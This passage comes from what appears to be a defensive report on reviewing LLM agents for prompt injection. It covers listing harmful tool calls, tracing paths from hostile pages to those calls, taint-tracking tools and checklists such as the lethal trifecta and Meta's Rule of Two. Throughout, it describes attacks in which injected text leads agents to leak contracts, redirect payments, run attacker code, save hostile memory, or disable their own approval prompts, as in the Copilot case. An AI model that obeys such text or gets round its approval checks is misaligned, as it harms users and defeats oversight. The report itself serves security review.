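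The labels don't always show where private data comes in. In one test, the testers sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them out. Trail of Bits labels this attack INJECTION and CTX_OUT, without CTX_IN, presumably because the page the user asked about already held the private data. A reviewer who expects hostile text only from unfamiliar sites could overlook this case, since the text can come from any site that shows one user's writing to another.

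The scheme has limits as a general inventory. It has no separate zone for the files and programs on the user's computer, so reviewers of a coding agent would need to add one. The classes also show which way data moves but not how much the data matters, so leaking a first name and leaking a medical record get the same label.

### Grouping and ranking the harms

Reviewers therefore sort the calls a second time, by harm. Going through the groups one at a time for every tool helps them avoid stopping at data theft, which is usually the first harm that comes to mind:

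- **Disclosure:** the agent sends a contract to an outside address.
- **Unauthorised change or payment:** it transfers money, deletes files or unlocks a door.
- **Code execution:** it runs a program that the attacker chose, which can then do anything the agent's own account can do.
- **Impersonation:** it writes to a colleague from the user's address.
- **Persistence:** it saves a hostile instruction to memory, or sets up a rule that forwards all future mail to the attacker.
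- **Denial of service:** it fetches pages in a loop until the company has used up its paid allowance.

A call can belong to more than one group. The forwarding rule, for example, is a form of persistence that also discloses every message that arrives afterwards. Zhan's team divided its 62 attacker instructions more coarsely, into 30 that did direct harm (financial, physical or to data security) and 32 that stole data. The team had no separate category for persistence or denial of service.

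Reviewers rank the calls by how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and how many people it would affect. OpenAI's guide similarly recommends rating each tool low, medium or high, based on whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and what it could cost. These ratings are quick to assign, but they apply to whole tools rather than individual calls. A page-fetching tool would probably be rated low because it is read-only and costs nothing, even though a call to it can leak whatever is in the context.

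Reviewers who rank the calls may also find that the most obvious one is not the most damaging. In the supplier example, the agent could email the contract to a stranger. It could also email the company's accounts department, in the user's name, and ask them to pay the supplier's next invoice into a new bank account. Leaking the contract is permanent and exposes two companies. A bank might be able to reverse the payment, but the sum could be far larger than any loss from the contract. If the developer limits recipients to people inside the company, the agent can no longer send the contract to a stranger, but it can still email the accounts department. Reviewers who had listed only the contract leak would think the limit had solved the problem.

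Published scoring systems turn such comparisons into numbers, but someone still has to decide who could be hurt and how badly. Doshi and colleagues offer a method for this, adapted from a safety-engineering technique common in aviation. They list everyone with a stake in the system, including people who never use it, then write down what each of them values and turn each value into a possible loss. For the calendar agent, the user values privacy and could lose it, and the other people at a meeting value timely notice and could miss a change. After listing the losses, they ask which behaviour of the agent would cause each one.

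The worst call also differs between deployments of the same agent. If a hobbyist runs a coding agent on a laptop with one public repository, the worst call might upload private files from another folder. If a company runs the same agent on a build server that holds credentials for releasing software, a single push could deliver the attacker's code to every customer. Anthropic's configuration reference describes how companies can tell the classifier which repositories and domains they trust, where they keep sensitive data, which servers are in production and whether the agent runs in a container with restricted network access. A reviewer needs the same facts, and a ranking copied from another company's review may be wrong even if the software is identical.

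### How complete can the list be?

The quickest way to make a list is to search the code for functions already known to be dangerous. *Agent Audit* (2026), which describes an automated analyser for agent software, gives three examples: `eval()`, which runs text as code, `subprocess.run()`, which starts another program, and `cursor.execute()`, which sends a command to a database. This search takes little effort, and different reviewers will get the same result from the same code.

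Searching an agent's code for sensitive operations, however, turns up far too many candidates. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, searched 67 agent repositories for eight categories of sensitive operation, including running commands, accessing files, using the network and controlling a browser. The search found 23,866 candidates, an average of about 356 per repository. Cui separately reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in a controlled setting. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had safeguards or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. Those 22 were not a random sample, so they don't show how many of the other candidates are dangerous. They do show that a reviewer who finds a powerful function still has to check how its use is restricted. Cui illustrates this with three tools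 that run the same system command. One passes the model's text straight to the command, another replaces that text with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values.

A fixed list also misses calls that are harmful only in a particular application. In one case from Cai and colleagues, a web page contained a hidden instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in an analyst's style. The agent then called its `write_report` tool with the patient's diagnosis and treatment in the text. A general list of dangerous operations would not normally include a report-writing function, and whether this call does harm depends on who reads the report. Cai and colleagues' system starts with a default list of sources and sinks for common tools, and users add the ones specific to their application.

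These additions require knowledge that a search for function names can't provide. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* gives two examples: that a particular piece of text contains a secret, and that only the owner of a workspace should be able to open it. The paper suggests that a language model could propose such rules, which people could then turn into automatic searches or use to decide what to check by hand. That might shorten the work, but the model's mistakes about the application will leave calls off the list.

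Reviewers who start from losses, as Doshi's team does, catch some of what both methods miss, including harm from a call that the agent fails to make. The team's calendar agent must email every attendee after it moves a meeting, but a hostile event description could make it move the meeting and tell no one. Every call the agent made would be legitimate, and a list of damaging calls wouldn't naturally include the missing email. Reviewers can cover this by listing the call together with the condition that makes it harmful, as in "move a meeting without notifying the attendees".

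The reliability of the list depends mostly on how narrow the agent is. Doshi's team chose an agent with one job, and they argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precisely what such an agent must never do. If an agent has three tools and a known set of users, reviewers can work through every combination, but they can't list every command for a tool that runs any command. For that tool, they can list what its account can reach, such as files, stored credentials and network addresses, and take the worst use of those as the entry. For a browsing agent, the equivalent entry is anything the user could do on each site where they are logged in.

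## How is the path from the page to the call traced?

To find which damaging calls a web page's author could cause, reviewers trace each call back through the design and check whether text from a page can reach the point where the model chooses the call or fills in its arguments. They can do this by hand from a diagram of the agent. Researchers have also built tools that look for such paths in an agent's source code or in the logs of its runs.

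### The procedure by hand

1. Draw the design as a directed graph. Give a box to the model, each tool, each place where the agent stores anything, each other agent it works with, and the screen that displays its answers. Draw an arrow from one box to another wherever text can move that way.
2. Mark every source. Web pages are the obvious one, but Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, also list database documents, the descriptions and outputs of tools, memory from earlier sessions and messages from other agents.
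3. Start at a damaging call and work backwards. Ask which box supplies each argument, and what decides that the call happens at all. Repeat this for each box until the trail reaches a source or runs out of arrows.
4. Write down every check along the way, and whether code, a model or a person performs it.
5. Keep every path that no deterministic control interrupts.

In the supplier example, the damaging call is the email that carries the contract. The model supplies the recipient and body based on its context, which contains the user's request, the mailbox search results and the supplier's page. The page is a source, so the path is complete. If a classifier scans incoming pages and the user has to approve each email, the reviewers note both checks but still keep the path, because the classifier depends on a model's judgement and the approval depends on a person's.

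*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a reason for this strictness. It argues that without enforcement by code, authorisation becomes "an exploit-discovery problem". The company is then safe only until someone finds a text that works.

Working backwards from the call limits the review to calls that are already on the list. If reviewers traced forwards from the page instead, they would soon reach every tool the model can use, including the harmless ones.

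### Agents that run in a loop

The drawing is easiest to use when an agent's steps are fixed. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems into four levels by how freely the model decides what happens next. At level 0, a request leads to one call to one model. At level 1, the system runs several steps in a fixed order, and its designers can often remove a dangerous path by rearranging them. At level 2, the model chooses between branches but can never return to an earlier step, so reviewers can list every route. At level 3, which includes the browsing and email agents in this report, the model freely decides which tool to call and when to stop.

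Reviewers only need to know whether any route leads from the page to the damaging call, so they can use the graph instead of listing every possible run. At level 3, the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of steps, and NVIDIA considers it generally impractical to list them in advance. An agent with only three tools has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of ten calls, but its graph has only a handful of boxes.

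A fetched page can nearly always influence any tool call, because every tool result goes back to the model and the model can call every tool. For a level 3 agent, reviewers therefore do most of the useful work in step 4, where they find out which checks stand between the model and each tool.

### Data dependence and control dependence

Step 3 has two questions because text from a page can affect a call in two ways. A call has a data dependence on the page if text from the page appears in one of its arguments, even reworded. In the supplier example, the recipient's address comes from the attacker's paragraph. A call has a control dependence on the page if the page's content determines whether the agent makes the call, or which call it makes. If text on a page leads a home assistant to unlock the front door, the unlock call may contain nothing from the page.

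Cai and colleagues describe an agent that normally searches the web and then runs some code. A poisoned search result, disguised as a compliance update, states that all results must first go to an outside address, so the agent sends its research there instead of running the code. Cai and colleagues present this as control dependence that leaves no trace of the page's text in the call, but the outside address in the call came from the poisoned result. Real attacks will often involve both control and data dependence.

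Reviewers need to distinguish between a page supplying a value for the call and a page influencing what the agent chooses to do, because a check on arguments may stop only the first. If code restricts an agent's emails to addresses inside the company, an attacker can't insert an outside address. Text on the page can still lead the agent to send a confidential contract to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

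Cai and colleagues define control dependence by comparing the original run with a second run that has neutral text in place of the page. The page controlled a call if none of the page's content appears in the call's original arguments, but the call is missing from the second run or has different arguments there. A reviewer working from a drawing has no runs to compare, but under assumed compromise the comparison is unnecessary because any text in the context may determine any later call.

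### Why ordinary taint tracking loses the trail

Security engineers have long used taint tracking to follow data through ordinary programs. The tracker labels data from an untrusted source as tainted. Whenever the program copies a labelled value or combines it with another, the result inherits the label. The tracker raises an alarm if a labelled value reaches a dangerous operation. This works because a program moves values between specific locations in memory, and the tracker can observe each move.

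A language model takes in its whole context and produces new tokens, with no identifiable step that copies a sentence from the page into an argument of the call. Engineers can try to recover the link by comparing the wording of the two, but models routinely summarise, translate and paraphrase what they read. For example, the hidden instruction asked the research agent for a memo about a patient in an analyst's style, and the memo contained no exact phrase from the source. A control dependence may leave no text to compare.

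### Treating every later call as tainted

The conservative approach is to treat everything the model writes, and every tool call it makes, as tainted once the agent has read something a stranger could have written. Lynch and Harang, who work on security at NVIDIA, state the rule as "Once tainted, always untrusted". In NVIDIA's version, software marks the whole run once untrusted data has entered it, then blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise them again. The mark applies to the run rather than to individual pieces of text, so it remains even if the model paraphrases the untrusted data.

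This rule produces many false alarms. Cai's team built TaintBench, a collection of 400 test scenarios. In 140 of them, an agent reads from a source and calls a sink, but nothing passes from one to the other. If the read comes first in each, the rule flags all 140. A user who has to approve every email the agent sends after reading its first web page will get false alarms daily and may stop reading the requests. NVIDIA describes manual approval of every sensitive call as a last resort.

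In a design review, however, those 140 alarms are harder to dismiss. A run in which a web page happens not to alter the agent's report uses the same tools, in the same order, as a run in which the page's text determines what the report says. Reviewers want to know what the page's author could do, so the path belongs in their results either way. This gives them a long list of paths, which they can shorten only by adding deterministic controls or removing tools.

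### Paths through memory, files and other agents

A mark showing that a run has read untrusted text disappears when the run ends, but the attacker's text may stay in memory, and a later run that reads it starts without the mark. Reviewers can account for this by drawing an arrow into and out of each store. Anything the agent writes after an untrusted read then counts as an untrusted source whenever an agent reads it, even in a later run. The same applies to messages to other agents and their replies.

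Files need particular care because agents take instructions from some of them. Lynch and Harang demonstrated this with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which treats the contents of a file named `.cursorrules` as additional instructions. They hid commands in the file using invisible characters, so a programmer who opened it would see only a request to write secure code.

They also described an attack on an agent that tests proposed changes to a software project. The attacker publishes a fake software package and proposes a change that adds its name to the project's dependency file. When a user asks the agent to test open proposals, the agent installs the listed packages, and the fake one runs the attacker's code during installation. The install command may contain only the name of the dependency file, so a reviewer who checks the command's arguments will find nothing suspicious.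 To find this path, the reviewer has to trace the packages back to the file and check who can change it.

### Tracing from logs

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find such flows after the fact. It takes the complete log of an agent's run, including tool calls, memory operations and the model's intermediate reasoning, and builds a graph of where each piece of content came from. When the agent writes something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the taint labels alongside it and restores them when a later session retrieves it. At each sink, it looks for evidence in this order:

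1. an exact copy of a marker that NeuroTaint had added to the source's text
2. shared wording, measured as the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter text, with an alarm normally at 0.15
3. similar meaning, measured by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them
4. similar meaning between the call and one part of the source, because a planted sentence has little effect on the average meaning of a long page

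If all four fail, NeuroTaint checks for control dependence. It gives a language model the history with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call and gives its own confidence score for that prediction.

The team tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, which covers 20 agent frameworks. Half of its 400 scenarios contain a real flow from source to sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each scenario ran five times, with the majority result counting. About 92% of NeuroTaint's alarms were correct, and it caught 93.5% of the real flows. The baseline was FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labelled sources and sinks and known routes between tools. It scored 50.5% and 54%. The results for the main groups of scenarios were:

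| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text reappears in the same or similar words | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Source text passes through several rounds of rewriting | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source decides the call | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow, though a source and a sink both occur | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but the call is on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |

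The bottom row shows a serious weakness. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in every scenario where the agent wrote about the same subject as the page without using the page's content. Such scenarios make up 14 of the 400 in TaintBench, but they may be far more common in practice because agents usually read pages about the subject they are working on.

A second model can filter the alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 203, it rejected the 16 false ones and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. But its instructions told it to pass cases of mere topical overlap, and its input included each scenario's identifier and type of flow, which a reviewer of real logs would not have as help.

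The comparison with FIDES is also less lopsided than it appears. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, which suggests a problem with how the team connected it to them. On the older *InjecAgent* tests, where the task was only to recognise unsafe runs, both systems were nearly perfect.

A log also records only what happened. When Cai's team ran the scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. The team attributes the drop at least partly to the stronger model stopping some attacks before the agent reached the sink. Those paths were still in the design, and a different attack text might have reached the sink. Reviewers can therefore use a log to prove that a path exists, but a clean log doesn't justify removing a path from the drawing.

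### Tracing in source code

Analysing source code can reveal calls that no agent has made yet. AgentSecGraph, an analyser Cui built for the search of agent repositories, starts from each sensitive operation and works backwards through the code to see whether a value supplied to the agent's tool could reach it. It stops tracing a value if the code overwrites it with a constant. It also records anything that looks like a safeguard, such as a restriction on file locations.

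AgentSecGraph found evidence of such a dependency for 41% of the 23,866 candidate operations and a possible safeguard for 13%. It found a dependency for 84% of operations that write files but only 1.9% of those that control a browser. The low figure is weak evidence about whether browser control is safe, because the analyser follows values mostly within a small stretch of code, and agent frameworks often connect the model to its tools in ways it can't follow. This kind of analysis currently offers little to reviewers of a browsing agent.

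Cui measured how much of the relevant security information each representation preserved in nine cases. AgentSecGraph's full graph kept 91.1%, a simplified graph kept 40%, and a bare record of the sensitive operation kept 20%. Only the full graph showed the safeguards, which were present in five cases. This supports step 4 of the manual procedure, since the danger of a path is hard to judge without its checks. But a recorded safeguard may still be inadequate, and Cui says only that each one "may" guard the operation. Cui does not report how many real vulnerabilities AgentSecGraph finds or misses.

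Source code also doesn't show which permissions an agent will have once a company installs it, and AgentSecGraph recovered no information about privileges in the full search. Nor does the code show how text from a page reaches an argument, because that step happens inside the model. Reviewers therefore use assumed compromise, which means they treat any argument the model supplies after reading the page as if the page's author had supplied it.

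### Tracing followed by an attack

Some tools run the agent to find out whether a path works. AgentFuzz, an early example from 2025, uses directed fuzzing to find prompts that drive an agent to a sensitive operation. It generates many prompts automatically and uses feedback from each run to steer the next ones towards that operation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, combined this approach with a search of the source code in a tool called TrustProbe. The hostile text in their tests comes from an installed skill rather than a web page. TrustProbe works in four stages:

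1. It finds sensitive operations in the agent's code and traces backwards through the functions that call them.
2. For each path, a language model writes a plausible skill containing a unique marker.
3. TrustProbe installs the skill, runs the agent and revises the skill if the attack stalls. It confirms a path only if the agent reaches the operation, the marker appears in the operation's arguments, and the run follows the traced path.
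4. It checks separately for actual harm, such as a changed test file or a request arriving at a server the researchers control.

Across 11 open-source agents, the search found 1,566 paths. The agents reached the sensitive operation on 1,150 of them, and TrustProbe confirmed 104 as vulnerabilities. Of these, 49 let the skill's author inject commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 modified files, 5 involved network requests, and 1 ran injected code.

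The remaining 1,462 paths are not necessarily safe. TrustProbe grouped the paths by operation and limited each group to eight rounds of revision or 15 minutes, so an attacker who kept trying for longer might succeed. All the agents ran on a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Wang's team also compared TrustProbe with AgentFuzz and with LLMSmith, an older tool that searches code for dangerous call paths. They used the four agents written in Python, which had 20 confirmed vulnerabilities in total. LLMSmith found five and produced 328 false reports. AgentFuzz found none in about 2,425 attempts over 57 hours. TrustProbe's score of 100% was guaranteed, because the 20 vulnerabilities were the ones it had already found. The other tools were also at a disadvantage because LLMSmith recognises only three kinds of sensitive operation, and AgentFuzz attacks through prompts, while these vulnerabilities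 depended on skills.

Of the 104 attacks that succeeded as installed skills in TrustProbe, only 33 still worked when the researchers pasted the same text into an ordinary user message. The agents' own software tells the model to read and follow an installed skill, but a pasted message comes with no such instruction. Neither does a web page, so TrustProbe's results can't be applied to pages. They do show why reviewers need to trace each source separately, even when several lead to the same call.

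The most useful result for manual tracing is that 31 of 89 vulnerabilities still worked under the strictest usable approval settings. These 89 were in the eight agents with configurable approval controls. In some cases the agent reached the operation by a route that bypassed the approval rules, and in others the rules didn't cover the operation. A reviewer who notes that "the agent asks before running commands" may therefore be describing a check that is not on the path. Step 4 requires finding where the check happens in the code and confirming that every route to the call passes through it.

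### What the drawing misses

Tracing by hand is weak in a different way, because reviewers can follow only the arrows they have drawn. They may not know that a chat service fetches links to build previews, or that a tool has gained a new function since the drawing was made. They may also trust the wrong source. In ten of Cai's scenarios, the attacker's content came through a source that the labels treated as trusted or did not cover, and FIDES, which depends on those labels, caught only one. A reviewer who marks a company's internal wiki as trusted without asking whether customers' messages get copied into it will make the same mistake.

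Logs and code searches can help correct the drawing. If a log shows text moving between two boxes with no arrow between them, the drawing is wrong. If a code search turns up an operation that belongs to no box, the tool inventory is incomplete. Reviewers can't delete an arrow based on either kind of evidence, because the log may be too short and the search may have missed part of the path. They can delete it once they have found the code that makes the movement impossible.

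### Which paths violate the user's intent?

A complete trace still includes paths that the user wants. If someone asks an agent to read a price on a supplier's page and email it to a colleague, text from the page is supposed to reach the email. NeuroTaint would correctly report a flow, even though nothing was wrong. Reviewers need a definition of a safe path so they can distinguish this email from the one carrying the contract.

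Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose such a definition. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent as it turns a request into tool calls. They argue that this holds if four properties hold together:

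- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user. A user can delegate this authority, for example by asking the agent to follow a recipe on a page, but only within the scope of that request.
- **Data flow integrity:** data reaches only the destinations it is allowed to reach, and labels on sensitive data persist between sessions.
- **Judgment integrity:** text that is irrelevant to the task does not change the agent's conclusions.
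- **Tool integrity:** each tool does what it declares and nothing more.

Instruction integrity rules out unwanted control dependence, and data flow integrity rules out unwanted data dependence. The email with the contract violates both, but the email with the price satisfies both because the user asked for the action and the colleague is allowed to know the price.

Judgment integrity covers a harm that tracing handles badly. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its conclusion. If someone adds irrelevant text *δ* to the material, the conclusion should stay the same:

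*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Suppose an agent compares products for a shopper, and one seller's page claims that experts everywhere prefer its product. If the agent then buys that product, it has made the kind of call the user asked for. Reviewers will find the path from the page to the purchase, but removing it would make the task impossible, since the agent can't compare products without reading about them. The definition is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which sentences are irrelevant and what the correct conclusion would have been.

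The reviewers' graph may not show violations of tool integrity. For example, if an image-making skill secretly reads the user's passwords and sends them to a server, the graph lacks an arrow showing that transfer.

Qu's team checked 11 existing defences against the four properties, and none fully covered all of them. CaMeL, which takes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, got full marks for instruction and data flow integrity and no marks for the other two. The team says this is because engineers can isolate or label tool calls and their arguments, but an agent often has to base its judgement on the untrusted text itself. The existing guarantees also have drawbacks, because an agent that plans without seeing untrusted content can't adapt its plan to what it finds on a page, and someone has to write data flow rules for every new tool.

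Reviewers can use the four properties to judge a path they have already found, but not to find one. Applying the properties also requires knowing what the user meant to authorise. That is easy to state for the supplier's page, but when a user has told an agent to "deal with my inbox", it may be impossible to say in advance which emails the user would have wanted it to send.

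## Can a checklist of capabilities replace the tracing?

Tracing every path takes time, and a developer about to connect another tool to an agent may want an answer within minutes. Simon Willison and Meta have each published a short checklist that can give one. Both cover what an agent can do but not how text moves between its parts. They are good for rejecting a design quickly but less reliable for approving one, because a reviewer may miss one of the agent's capabilities.

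### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Data theft is possible only if an attacker can get an instruction to the model, the agent can read data worth stealing, and the data can get out. If any of these three conditions is missing, the theft fails even if the model fully obeys the attacker.

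More than one tool can give an agent the same capability, so removing a capability may mean removing several tools. In the supplier example, an agent without the page-fetching tool is still exposed to untrusted content, because anyone can email the user and the agent reads the mailbox. Removing the email tool leaves the page-fetching tool, which can send data out in a web address. One connector can also supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, through which an agent could read a stranger's instructions, read private files and publish them.

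Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, writes that the outward route is generally the easiest of the three to remove. In one of his examples, a coding agent uses a connector for the database service Supabase. An attacker could use a support ticket to instruct the agent to copy a private table into that same ticket, where the attacker could read it. Making the connector read-only closes that route because the data leaves through a database write.

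The trifecta doesn't cover harmful changes that need no private data. A home assistant that reads web pages and can unlock the front door may have nothing worth stealing, so it passes the test, yet a hostile page could still make it open the door. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a banking example in which a bill contains an instruction for the agent to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. The user loses the money even though the transfer reveals nothing the attacker didn't already know.

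### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, widens the third capability to include such changes. The name comes from a rule for programmers working on the Chromium browser, who may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

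- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an assistant that reads and answers its user's mail. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and send them back. Meta gives three ways to stop this, each named after the two properties the bot keeps. In the [BC] version, the bot reads only mail from trusted senders. In the [AC] version, it has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. In the [AB] version, it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or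 after a person has checked the draft.

Meta also describes three other hypothetical agents:

| Agent | What it keeps | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant [AB] | Web searches; the user's private information for bookings | [C]: a person confirms every action, and the agent can't visit addresses it has constructed itself |
| Research assistant [AC] | Web results; forms and requests to any address | [B]: the browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets limited private information beyond the user's first prompt |
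| Internal coding agent [BC] | Some production systems; the power to change them | [A]: software filters incoming data by who wrote it, and people review what the filter wrongly flags |

The travel assistant still makes bookings, and the research assistant may still hold whatever the user typed. Dropping a letter often means the developer has put a control on that property and trusts it. Whether the control deserves that trust depends on where it sits and what it checks, which reviewers learn by tracing. For example, if Email-Bot could write only to trusted recipients, it could still send the accounts department a fake payment request, as in the supplier example.

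### Untrusted input and the power to change things

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In November 2025, Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule for covering state changes, then added an update objecting to that label for the pair [A] and [C]. He argued that an agent with this pair can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He also acknowledged that an exception for one pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

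Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without [B] can freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, such as systems inside a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading covers many of the cases that worried Willison. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can post to or delete from a company's public blog. It holds no private data, so it passes the trifecta test. If the blog counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision. But to decide whether the blog counts, someone has to know which calls would do damage, and that means listing the sinks. Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's own user, but an agent posting from a throwaway account could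 fill a stranger's forum with spam. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not sufficiently address.

Restricting [C] can leave a similar gap. Dongol models an agent that may fetch only one permitted address, with no data attached. The agent can't leak anything, but a hostile email can still make it fetch that address without the user asking. The harm depends on what the request triggers. It might do nothing, or it might confirm an order.

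Reviewers can easily overlook an agent's ability to change its own settings. In a published attack on GitHub Copilot that Dongol also analyses, a comment in a source file contained instructions for the agent to turn off its approval prompts and then run a command. The agent could edit its settings file without asking. A checklist would have recorded that a person had to approve commands, but a single permitted edit to that file removed the requirement.

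In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an annotated copy of Meta's post, a security practitioner asks whether [C] includes the agent's internal state, which matters for agents with saved memory. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads web pages and the user's mail but can't send anything, and it saves a note containing instructions from a hostile page. On Tuesday it can send mail but can't read web pages. Each session seems to have only two properties, yet the agent may read the note on Tuesday and forward the mail. Reviewers applying the rule will catch this only if they count writing to memory as [C] or reading from it as [A].

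### Changing configuration during a session

Meta says an agent can safely move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In its example, an agent browses the internet as [AC], then disables communication and makes a one-way switch to [B] when it opens internal systems. Meta omits the details but advises developers to make sure an attack can't complete the chain from [A] through [B] to [C].

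The switch has to be one-way because the hostile page stays in the context. Disabling communication is not enough. A page the agent read earlier could still make it delete internal records, so the developer has to remove damaging writes too.

Dongol tested several orderings using proofs that a computer program checks line by line. He compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. A design is secure if an attacker can cause no leak or action that they couldn't also cause with the reference agent. These are his results for agents that read a stranger's email:

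| When the agent loses the dangerous tools | Result |
|---|---|
| At or before the first untrusted read | Secure |
| After the untrusted read, but before it reads the secret | Insecure: the attacker can get private data already in memory |
| After it has read both | Insecure: the attacker can get the secret |
| At the untrusted read, but it regains them with the old text still in its context | Insecure |
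| At the untrusted read, and it regains them only in a fresh session | Secure |

Meta's example follows the order in the second row. It is safe against leaks only if the agent holds nothing private when it starts browsing.

The security results depend on restrictive assumptions. An earlier paper that Dongol extends, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), proves that removing the tools at the first untrusted read, and never restoring them, prevents additional leaks whatever the agent's plan. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance. Dongol's agents also choose their plan before reading anything untrusted, whereas most browsing agents decide what to do next after each page. Removing the tools early can also block legitimate actions. In the banking example, it stops the payment of the legitimate bill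 as well as the fraudulent payment.

### What the checklist doesn't show

Private data can arrive in the user's own prompt. Suppose a user pastes a draft contract into the research assistant and asks it to look up the other company. Meta's limit on the assistant's private information applies only "beyond the initial prompt", so the agent still counts as [AC]. A hostile page could contain instructions to open a web address that includes the contract's terms. Trail of Bits leaked a user's name in a similar way. For this risk, Meta advises informing users how their data might be shared. A developer can't know before launch what users will paste, so they should probably tick [B] for any agent that accepts free text and can contact arbitrary addresses.

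A tool can also do more than its description says. *ACaM* (2026) uses the term "capability laundering" for an agent with a dangerous capability that no tool's description declares. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a server whose tools worked on one fixed repository, but an attacker who influenced a file path could reach a file outside it. Someone ticking boxes from the descriptions would miss [B]. They could just as easily miss [C]. Notion's web search tool accepted full web addresses, so a hostile PDF could get the agent to send out a client list through a search.

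### The critics and Meta's reply

Meta's post drew many objections in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One commenter doubted that an agent with only two properties would be much use to the general public, and expected human supervisors to approve everything without looking. Meta partly concedes this, saying that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

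Another commenter asked whether the data in a company's customer records counts as trusted. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, including records that a public form can add to. The commenter pointed out that this makes any customer database containing an email untrusted, even though a business may regard it as its most reliable source. By this strict standard, [A] is true of most office agents, so the real choice is between [B] and [C].

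The objection most relevant to tracing was that taint tracking is more general, because it also covers the records an agent changes after reading untrusted text. The three letters don't capture this. Willison, who had called the rule the best practical advice available, replied that he considered it a step forward purely as a communication tool.

A co-author from Meta told the critics that the rule is a minimum bar and isn't sufficient for security. The post says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers. A compliant design can still fail, according to the post, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. The post also says the rule supplements ordinary principles such as giving each program only the privileges it needs.

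### Which decisions take minutes?

A checklist is most useful when it leads to a rejection. If an unsupervised agent can read private mail, open any web page and contact any address, reviewers can tell that a path exists without drawing it. They can reject the design or ask for one of those capabilities to be removed. Software can also apply the rule. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives an example policy under which no agent may have permission to read the database together with permission to send external email or make web requests. If a request would combine them, a filter removes the external permission.

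Reviewers can also use a checklist to decide what to examine first. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which profiles listings of agent skills, found 628 that met the trifecta, few enough to read by hand. Skills missing from that list aren't necessarily safe. Of the listings that code analysis or a test run flagged as risky, both methods flagged fewer than a third. An automated check may also leave out a whole capability. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) checks only for private data and external communication, because exposure to untrusted content depends on how people use a skill.

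Reviewers can approve a design in minutes only when a capability is plainly absent. An agent on a machine with no network connection can't send data to an attacker's server during its run, and reviewers can confirm this without knowing its prompts. They need a traced path if the capability is present but a control restricts it, if permissions change during a session, or if anything the agent writes can reach a later session. They also need one whenever the agent has to keep all three properties. In that case the checklist requires only that someone supervise the agent, and reviewers still have to find out which calls the supervisor will see.

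## How is a traced path tested?

Reviewers who have traced a path from a hostile page to a damaging call can test it in two ways. They can replace the model with a stub, a short program that makes the damaging call every time, to see whether the surrounding code stops it. They can also give the real model hostile text and see whether it makes the call. They need to keep the two results separate, because if the real model ignores the text, the second test doesn't show whether anything else would have stopped the call.

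### The stub test

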